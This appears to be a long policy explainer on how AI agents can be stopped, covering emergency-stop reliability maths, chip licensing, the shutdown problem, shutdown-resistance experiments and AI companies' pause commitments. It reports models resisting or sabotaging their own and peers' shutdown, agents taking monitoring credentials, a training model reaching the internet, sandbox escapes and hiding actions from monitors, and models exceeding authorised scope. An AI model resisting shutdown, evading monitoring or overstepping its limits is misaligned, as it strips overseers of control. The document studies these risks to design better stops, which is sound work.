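In a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, ITPro reports. Kiteworks sells data security software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the finding is plausible because a company can run an agent for months without needing an emergency stop.

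An unused stop can fail without anyone noticing. For example, someone may change an administrator's password, or add a server without connecting it to the stop system. Safety engineers estimate the chance of such a hidden failure with a formula in which λ is the number of hidden failures per year and T is the time in years between tests. The formula assumes that each test reveals any failure and that someone repairs it immediately.

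Just after a test, the chance that the stop is broken is zero. It then rises at an almost steady rate, reaching about λT just before the next test. The average over the whole period is half of that:

probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

If the stop has a hidden failure once every five years on average (0.2 a year) and is tested yearly, it would fail about one in ten times someone needed it (0.2 × 1 / 2 = 0.1). With monthly tests, it would fail about one in 120 times (0.2 × (1/12) / 2 ≈ 0.008).

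IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts these probabilities into bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). The bands in the table apply to functions needed no more than once a year.

| Time between tests | Probability of failure on demand | Band |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.1 | Just misses SIL 1 (0.01 to below 0.1) |
| One month | 0.008 | SIL 2 (0.001 to below 0.01) |
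| One day | 0.0003 | SIL 3 (0.0001 to below 0.001) |

SIL 4, the strictest band, runs from 0.00001 to below 0.0001. The approximation slightly overstates the risk. An exact calculation for yearly tests gives 0.094, which is barely inside SIL 1. A company could not claim any of these levels based on the number alone, because the standard also sets requirements for how engineers design and build the system.

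The formula assumes complete tests, which can be disruptive. A developer is unlikely to withdraw a model from all its customers every month to check that it can. Suppose that a monthly partial test can reveal 80% of hidden failures and only a yearly full test reveals the rest. The two parts then add up:

(0.16 × 1/12) / 2 + (0.04 × 1) / 2 ≈ 0.007 + 0.020 = 0.027

This is more than three times the figure for complete monthly tests, and it lowers the stop from SIL 2 to SIL 1. Most of the remaining risk comes from the part the company tests once a year. OpenAI's guide recommends practising the response before giving agents broad autonomy, with drills that include a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. These drills test whether staff know what to do as well as whether the software works.

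The formula doesn't account for design faults. If a stop ends the main agent but not its subagents, it will fail every time those subagents matter. A monthly test that checks only the main agent will still pass every time. Running the same test more often would lower the calculated risk without changing the actual risk. To find the fault, someone has to test a case that the designers overlooked.

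The formula also assumes that failures happen independently of the need to stop. This is reasonable for a valve that rusts, but not for an AI system that works against the stop. Such a system could disable the control just before doing something that warranted a stop, or behave normally during tests. The agents that took over part of OpenAI's infrastructure in July obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool. The average chance of a random fault is a poor guide to the risk in such a case. Keeping the stop on separate machines, with credentials that the agent cannot reach, gives better protection.

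### Copies that nobody can recall

Only someone who runs the agent, the model or the equipment can use the controls described so far. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no such control over downloaded copies. It can remove the download page, but this only makes new copies harder to get. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point, quoted by ITPro, says of AI in general that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down".

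The person running an individual copy can still end the process, a cloud company can close the account that rents the chips, and a website can block the traffic. These measures work only if the authorities or the victims can find where the copy is running. They are also weaker against someone who runs the model on their own machines and does not want to stop it.

Blocking one family of hosted models could halt many companies' widely used agents at once. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents in their index depend on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The index leaves out less popular agents and companies' internal ones, so it provides little evidence about the agents that would be hardest to stop.

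The same dependence makes a broad stop disruptive. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro that workflows built on a model could be interrupted overnight. He advises companies to avoid relying on one provider. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security recommends that they keep an inventory of the models they use and a fallback plan for important processes. Nine of the 30 indexed agents already let customers choose between models from different providers.

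However, a stop can fail if the harness responds to a provider's block by automatically switching to another company's model. The faulty agent may then carry on with the same instructions, memory and credentials. To prevent this, the provider would have to signal clearly that the block is a safety stop and not an ordinary outage, when switching is useful. The harness would have to obey that signal and keep the agent stopped.

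### Chips that need a licence

Some researchers have proposed building a control into AI chips, where it could also affect copies of published models. Under a scheme called offline licensing, a chip would work only with a current digital licence from a regulator or another authorised issuer. The chip would check the licence's signature and count how much computing it had done. When it had used up the computing allowed by the licence, it would shut down or slow down until it received a new one. The chip would not need a permanent internet connection.

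Refusing to renew a chip's licence would be a slow way to stop an agent. If each licence covered 30 days of normal use, the chip could keep running for up to 30 days after the refusal. Licences lasting an hour would be much faster, but a fault at the issuer could then stop lawful work on every licensed chip within an hour. A basic licence also does not identify which model the chip is running, so refusing to renew it would stop a hospital's work along with the agent if both used the same chip.

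Chips already in use would need an update, and those that could not be updated would stay outside the scheme. Owners could try to tamper with the hardware, and anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could make their own licences. Licensing might help a government restrict a large group of chips over weeks, but an operator whose agent is attacking someone now would still have to end the agent's process, revoke its credentials and cut its connections.

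## Whether an AI system will accept being stopped

An AI system is harder to stop if it resists. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argued in *Corrigibility* (2015) that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. For example, an agent whose only goal is to pay invoices will pay more of them if it keeps running, so it has this reason even without a survival instinct.

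### The shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is the task of designing a capable system that accepts being switched off. Soares and colleagues set several conditions for a solution. The system and any agents it creates should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button. The system should neither prevent the press nor cause it, and until then it should do its job well.

An obvious approach is to reward the system for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the size of the reward matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that finishing a job is worth 10 to the system and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button first. With some effort, which reduces the value of the finished job to 9, the system can cut the chance of a press to 10% or raise it to 90%. If the reward for shutting down is c, its options are worth:

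- leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c
- prevent the press: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c
- cause the press: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c = 0.9 + 0.9c

If c, the system's reward for being shut down, is below 7.75, the system's best option is to prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If c is above 10.25, its best option is to get the button pressed, and it might misbehave on purpose so that staff shut it down. Setting c to 10, the value of the job, avoids both problems by making the system indifferent to whether anyone presses the button, but an indifferent system also has no reason to keep the button working.

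Soares and colleagues argued that penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button do not solve the problem either, because the system would still have a reason to look for methods the penalties do not cover. They concluded that no known proposal met all their conditions.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the argument considers one goal at a time. An agent may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes, and resisting a shutdown would conflict with that one. A request to stop is also evidence that carrying on could do harm. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when asked. Thorstad disputes the claim that future systems would resist shutdown even when their actions would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. He does not dispute that some systems may resist in some situations,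 and that possibility is enough to matter for a stopping standard.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, proposed a system that is unsure what people want and treats a person's decision to switch it off as information. In their model, a robot is considering an action with value U to a human. U may be negative, and the robot knows only how likely each value is. It has three options:

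- It can act without asking, which is worth E[U], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means telling the human its plan and letting the human decide.

A well-informed human allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. The result is whichever is larger, U or 0, written max(U, 0). Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, its average cannot be less than the value of either other option:

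E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose that U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Then:

- acting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring to the human is worth more because the human blocks the harmful action. A robot designed to benefit the human therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working.

People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

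0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

This falls to 4, the value of acting without asking, when e is 1/3. If the human errs more often than that, the robot does better by bypassing the switch. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

Whether the robot defers depends on both its own confidence and the human's judgment. If the robot puts the probability of the good outcome at 0.98 instead of 0.8, acting is worth 9.4 and deferring is worth 9.8 − 10.2e, where e is the probability that the human judges wrongly. Deferring is then better only if e is below about 0.04, so the robot would override a person who is right 95% of the time. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be bad at its job.

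The main objection is that the robot's uncertainty has to be about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a robot can lose its incentive to obey if programmers make errors in specifying what it should value. For example, if they wrongly rule out that an action could be harmful, the robot will treat any attempt to stop it as the human's mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model also leaves out sources of information other than the human. A robot with such sources might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

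Language models do not normally choose each step by calculating an explicit U. The game therefore shows an incentive that a designer might aim for, but it cannot predict whether a particular agent will stop.

### Learning from interruptions and indifference to time

A system that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid being interrupted. If staff often halt a delivery robot at a busy crossing, for example, the robot receives less reward on that route and may learn to take a longer one where nobody stops it. Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 work on safely interruptible agents addresses this problem. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise it, "off-policy" learning methods can still find the best way of doing the task, as if nobody had interfered, provided there are limits on how often interruptions occur. These methods can learn the value of one course of action while following another.

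This protects the learning process from the effects of interruptions. Its main limitation is that it does not show that a trained system will allow an interruption if it can plan ahead and has a way to prevent one.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley instead proposes an agent with no preference for running longer. It can prefer one course of events to another only if both last the same time. It would rather pay ten invoices in an hour than five in an hour, but it has no preference between an hour's work and a day's work, so it has no reason to delay a shutdown.

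Thorstad describes a test of this idea by Cullen and colleagues (2026), in which software agents collected coins on a small grid and could press a button to make the game last longer. The reward encouraged them to choose each available game length equally often and to collect as many coins as possible within the length they chose. The trained agents did nearly as well as possible on both measures.

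Thorstad objects that longer runs are often better for people too. Suppose a short game yields 1 coin and a long one yields 100. An agent that chooses each length half the time averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100 by always extending the game. He calls this loss a "safety tax", and whether it is justified depends on how much systems would otherwise resist shutdown. For agents that can do serious damage, a moderate loss may well be acceptable.

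### What experiments have found

In 2025, the research group Palisade reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that some OpenAI models sometimes interfered with a shutdown despite explicit instructions to allow it. Thorstad discusses a fuller version of the study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that a shutdown was coming. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

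Google DeepMind researchers argue in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that conflicting instructions may have confused the models. According to Thorstad, the resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply. The DeepMind researchers still consider the concern legitimate, because a developer can't be sure its instructions cover every situation. Confusion is also a practical problem for emergency stops, since a person in a hurry may word the order badly.

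In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models stop when asked to during ordinary programming work. They inserted six kinds of shutdown request at different points in recorded sessions and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. Across three sets of tasks, they failed to stop in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases. Some carried on even after the signature check had confirmed the request, often giving unfinished work as the reason.

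The table shows results for the set with the highest overall rate. The last column covers fake requests that the researchers hid in files or data, which the AI system was supposed to ignore.

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
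| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

If a stop request is unsigned, a model has to guess whether it is genuine. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake requests but also 23% of the real ones, while Gemini usually obeyed both kinds. An attacker can easily halt an agent that obeys any stop request, so operators should sign theirs.

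Even a low rate of ignoring stop requests matters when an operator has to stop many agents. If 100 agents each had an independent 1.4% chance of ignoring a request, there would be about a 76% chance that at least one carried on.

Agents may also interfere with another agent's shutdown. Every model tested in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper, showed some behaviour that protected itself or another model. In a larger study published on 23 September 2026 and reported by Financial Express, Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff tested 17 models. Agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. The rate rose when there were more agents and when the shutdown was harder to reverse. Telling the agents not to interfere reduced the rate but did not bring it to zero.

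etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), a German news report, describes AI agents that sabotaged shutdown in 38.3% of trials. The researchers had only asked the agents to explore their surroundings, so unfinished work cannot explain the result. Giving them an unrelated task almost eliminated the interference, and presenting shutdown as routine reduced it considerably. The 38.3% figure is therefore a poor estimate for working agents, which usually have other tasks.

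The researchers stress that the result does not mean AI has become conscious, according to the Bulgarian news report *ИИ иска право на самозащита*. Financial Express reports that the experiments took place in controlled environments and do not show that current systems would resist a real shutdown or could defeat a properly designed one.

### Stops that do not need consent

The theory offers no design that reliably makes a system accept being stopped, and experiments show that current models sometimes resist it. A standard should therefore require a stop that is enforced outside the model and works without the agent's cooperation. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that agents be unable to modify the shutdown controls or the records of what each agent has started. It also applies the shutdown to agents that help run a test, as well as those being tested. Given the results for groups of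 agents, an operator should not rely on one agent to shut down another, especially one it has been working with.

Testing whether an agent obeys stop requests is still worthwhile because an external stop can fail. Suppose the external stop fails one time in ten, roughly the figure calculated earlier for a stop tested once a year, and the agent ignores 1.4% of requests. If the two failures are independent, both happen about once in 700 attempts. They would not be independent if the agent had disabled the external stop, so good test results cannot justify using a weaker external stop. Operators could also use the tests to see whether a new model version refuses more often than the last before giving it more freedom.

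The tests should include real and fake stop requests, several wordings, different points in a task and groups of agents. They should count an agent that carries on without comment as a failure. In the runs without signatures, 77% of failures were of this kind, so a tester looking only for open refusals would have missed most of them. Testing agents in groups is less common. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that current evaluations fail to measure how agents tend to behave together.

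A good score is only limited evidence that a system will accept being stopped. Biyani and colleagues note that their method would give full marks to an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two AI judges estimated how likely each transcript was to come from a test, and their average estimate was above 90% for the standard programming tasks. Tests based on recorded sessions with real developers were harder to recognise, with an average of 43% before the shutdown request, but the request raised this to 79%.

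These tests are research tools, and developers who use them do so voluntarily. A standard could set a maximum failure rate in advance. An agent that exceeded it would have to run with narrower permissions and a person monitoring it, or not run at all.

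## When developers have agreed to pause training or release

Several AI developers have promised to stop training a model, or not to release it, if it gains a dangerous ability before the right safeguards are ready. These promises appear in safety frameworks that the companies write themselves and can change, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that requires extra safeguards. A usable threshold needs a description of the ability, a test for it, a list of safeguards, and a rule for what happens if the safeguards are missing. The "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a good example.

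OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI first used ExploitBench, a set of tasks based on known software flaws. Astra scored 100%, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. So OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser, where it found previously unknown flaws and combined them to run commands on the underlying computer. The threshold refers to "many" systems, and the published expert tests covered a browser and an operating system,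 so OpenAI had to use its judgment to decide whether Astra met it.

The safeguards have to address both criminals who misuse the model and a model that acts without permission. The model could act without permission even during development, before any customer has access. The company has to wait until the safeguards are in place. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development of a Critical model while it worked out further protections.

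Developers set thresholds so that the rule for pausing is settled before a valuable model is ready for release. The UK government's 2023 paper *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* advised companies to set thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each one and be prepared to pause. Anthropic had published a policy of this kind that September.

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a framework with thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary and let each company choose its own thresholds.

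### Does crossing a threshold oblige a company to stop?

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR compared the first three policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and found conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. The companies' policies on halting have since diverged.

| Company | What follows when a model crosses a threshold | Must the company stop? |
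|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At the Critical level, development pauses until suitable safeguards exist | Yes, but OpenAI decides when the safeguards are good enough |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils review and approve a response plan | Only if the plan calls for it |
| Anthropic | The company assesses the risk and publishes a report on it | No general duty since February 2026 |

OpenAI's rule is the strictest of the three, but since April 2025 its framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and say publicly that it was making an adjustment. In September 2026, Lehane restated the commitment on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writing that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently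 safeguard.

*All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes a 2025 Google DeepMind rule that applies when a model reaches an "alert threshold". The company's AGI Safety Council is among the bodies that may approve the response. The council could decide to stop, but approving a plan to continue with better protection would also satisfy the quoted rule.

The law adds little to these promises. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but not to promise a pause. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for that law and the EU's AI Act, covers the company's released models. It covers internal models only where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. Much of what OpenAI paused in 2026 was internal training, so this document probably would not have required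 those pauses.

### Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own security and deployment requirements. Anthropic would pause if it could not meet the next level's requirements before its models reached that level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

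Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, stresses that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. Some of the protections it had planned became recommendations for the whole industry, including RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop most hacking operations by the most capable states.

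Two kinds of document replaced the pledge. Risk Reports assess the overall risk from Anthropic's models and go further than the report that accompanies each release. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists non-binding goals, and missing one does not stop a training run. In April, Anthropic announced that it had met two of these goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how data retention could improve its safeguards.

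Anthropic may still pause when it is ahead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No company has such a lead in a close race, so Anthropic would rarely pause when competition is strongest.

Anthropic told Business Insider, as Firstpost reports, that it made the change because of "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. In GovAI's summary of the argument, some of the old commitments made sense only if other companies matched them. Otherwise Anthropic might fall behind, which it thinks would itself be bad for safety.

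The employee who led the rewrite had pushed for the change for about a year. He adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. He also concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", and that the company was responsible for it.

That concession supports the critics' main complaint. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard any AI company's safety promises as worthless. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. The old pledge was valuable mainly because it would bind the company when stopping was expensive. Competition was foreseeable in 2023, so a pledge that Anthropic abandoned because of it offered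 less protection than it seemed to. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, although that promise left Anthropic free to decide which risks were intolerable.

Version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (April 2026) strengthened outside review by letting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

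### The pauses of 2026

Both companies paused work in 2026, though Anthropic did so after dropping its pledge. Most pauses followed an incident or a worrying result in a behaviour test, rather than a model reaching a capability threshold.

| What stopped | Trigger | How long | What came before a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident in July | Two weeks | More secure research systems and wider monitoring |
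| OpenAI's largest planned training run | The same incident, with early evidence about Astra | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Parts of Astra's development, and its release | Possible Critical hacking ability | A few weeks | OpenAI's judgment that the safeguards were sufficient |
| Anthropic's external hacking tests and higher-risk training environments | Its models' break-ins at three organisations | Several weeks for the training environments | Unclear |
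| OpenAI's training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days, to 1 October | Repairs, attacks on its own defences and no live internet access |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Still held back on 18 November | OpenAI's safety standards |

**Astra.** On 7 August, OpenAI said that Astra might be Critical and that it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House. Some training and tests that already met the stricter security rules continued, while many other jobs waited, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

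On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards good enough for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adds separate filters partly because about one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals. It also simulated the test that had led to the Hugging Face attack, with bait in the surrounding systems. Sol went for the bait in 56% of trials and Astra in none.

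The threshold therefore delayed a valuable product, which is some evidence that the rule constrained OpenAI. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, chose the safeguards and decided when they were sufficient. It is also unclear how much of the delay came from the threshold. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and the company then took extra time over safety.

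Reaching the Critical level again may not cause another halt, because once a company has safeguards it considers adequate for a level, the threshold mostly determines who gets access. On 5 November, OpenAI released a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

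OpenAI's first response to the Hugging Face incident, in August, was narrower and faster than the training pause. The company stopped its research clusters from running frontier models on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then reviewed the jobs one by one. This let safe work resume early, and OpenAI moved safety research to the new systems first.

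The stricter rules require extra computing power for as long as they apply. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors.

The second halt followed an incident on 20 September, a date that OpenAI confirmed in November. A research model in training contacted an outside chatbot by exploiting a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. The response was much quicker than in July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

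OpenAI then paused similar work on its most capable models, including runs that had shown no problems, which was reasonable because those runs might have had the same weakness. During the pause, it set teams of its own agents to break out of the research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers. OpenAI says that none of the routes to the internet was trivial to exploit without its monitors detecting it.

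Training resumed on 1 October, after repairs and improvements to monitoring and shutdown. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so containment matters more for them than for a released product.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had published weaknesses identified in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they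 had not verified the fixes. The pause led OpenAI to find and repair faults, but OpenAI alone decided whether it had repaired enough of them by 1 October.

**GPT-6.1 Astra.** Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's decision to drop the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A capability threshold would not necessarily catch this problem, because a model can be more likely than its predecessor to exceed its limits without being any better at hacking. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back.

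The same problem had arisen earlier on a smaller scale. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model trained for long tasks that failed in ways the existing tests did not cover, so those tests could not have triggered a pause. OpenAI paused employees' access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access.

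Anthropic halted external hacking tests after finding that its models had entered other organisations' systems. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings where a model practises tasks) for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Anthropic took these steps even though it had removed its pledge to pause, but they were limited and temporary. The old pledge could have required it to hold back more powerful models until safeguards were ready.

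### Safety cases before training continues

After the September incident, OpenAI proposed a different rule requiring developers to justify a training run before continuing it, ideally with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as nuclear power have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

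A safety case requires the developer to give good reasons to think training is safe before it goes ahead, whereas a threshold lets training continue unless a test finds a dangerous ability. A gap in the tests can therefore let a dangerous model pass a threshold, but in a safety case it should count as a gap in the developer's argument.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies this to reinforcement learning on frontier models. The argument has to cover three areas:

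- Alignment training should avoid rewarding bad behaviour. For example, developers would repair faulty tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and track whether it recognises that it is in a test.
- Containment should keep the model inside its sandbox. Developers would attack their own systems to find weaknesses and store the records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them.
- Monitoring should catch known kinds of misconduct. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

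*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Bu Shuqing, 2026) describes how OpenAI would review the safety case for a training run. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report, and the team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, a safety lead and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case, and this counts in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors must have enough access to check it.

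Suppose a safety case includes the claim that no agent in a run can reach the internet. The evidence might be that a team of strong models spent a week trying and failed, but the claim also depends on assumptions, such as correct DNS settings. If someone discovers a DNS mistake like the one in September, the argument no longer holds, even if no agent has exploited the mistake. OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause every affected run when this happens, so losing a reason to think a run is safe can be enough to stop it.

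Safety cases for AI are likely to be weaker than those for older technologies. OpenAI calls them "an aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each generation of models develops new abilities. Everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to train the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

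OpenAI has begun to apply this idea. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Control Room, the company's system for halting research jobs, also blocks frontier research models if the system itself fails. Both rules are voluntary, and OpenAI judges whether it has met them.

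### Pausing alone and pausing together

Fortune noted that the word "pacing" in OpenAI's August announcement echoed a public letter that several leading safety experts had signed. In a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry".

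Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to match that commitment, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. He implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and cited Meta's decision to delay one of its models over safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

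Coordination matters because a company that pauses alone may lose customers, revenue and influence to less careful rivals, while the dangerous technology arrives almost as soon. The table uses a simple model with two sets of invented figures to help show when this argument holds. Each figure is the outcome for one company, and higher is better.

| The company | Its rival | Outcome if getting ahead is very valuable | Outcome if an accident would hurt both |
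|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 3 | 3 |
| Pauses | Continues | 0 | 0 |
| Continues | Pauses | 4 | 2 |
| Continues | Continues | 1 | 1 |

If getting ahead is very valuable, the company does better by continuing whether or not its rival pauses. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival continues. Both companies therefore continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if they both paused. A promise to pause isn't enough, because each company gains by breaking it. A regulator could change the decision by imposing a penalty of more than 1 for continuing.

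If an accident would hurt both companies, each prefers to pause as long as the other does. Suppose pausing is worth 3 to a company if its rival also pauses and 0 if it doesn't, while continuing is worth 2 if the rival pauses and 1 if it doesn't. If the rival pauses with probability p, the expected value of pausing is 3p and that of continuing is 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so pausing is better when p is above one half. In this case the companies need good evidence about whether the other will pause more than they need penalties, and outside evaluators could supply some of it.

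The disagreement over unilateral pauses is partly about which set of figures is closer to reality. Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0 are consistent with both sets, because a company that pauses alone gets the worst outcome in each. Those reasons support a conditional promise to pause if others do, but they are weaker support for making no firm promise at all.

Another answer is that a developer that pauses alone may lose less than the argument assumes. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks in the summer and still began releasing Astra in early September. During an 11-day halt in September, it found faults that it would have wanted to fix anyway. These examples do not show that a company could withstand a pause of six months or a year, which a threshold might require if a safeguard proved hard to build.

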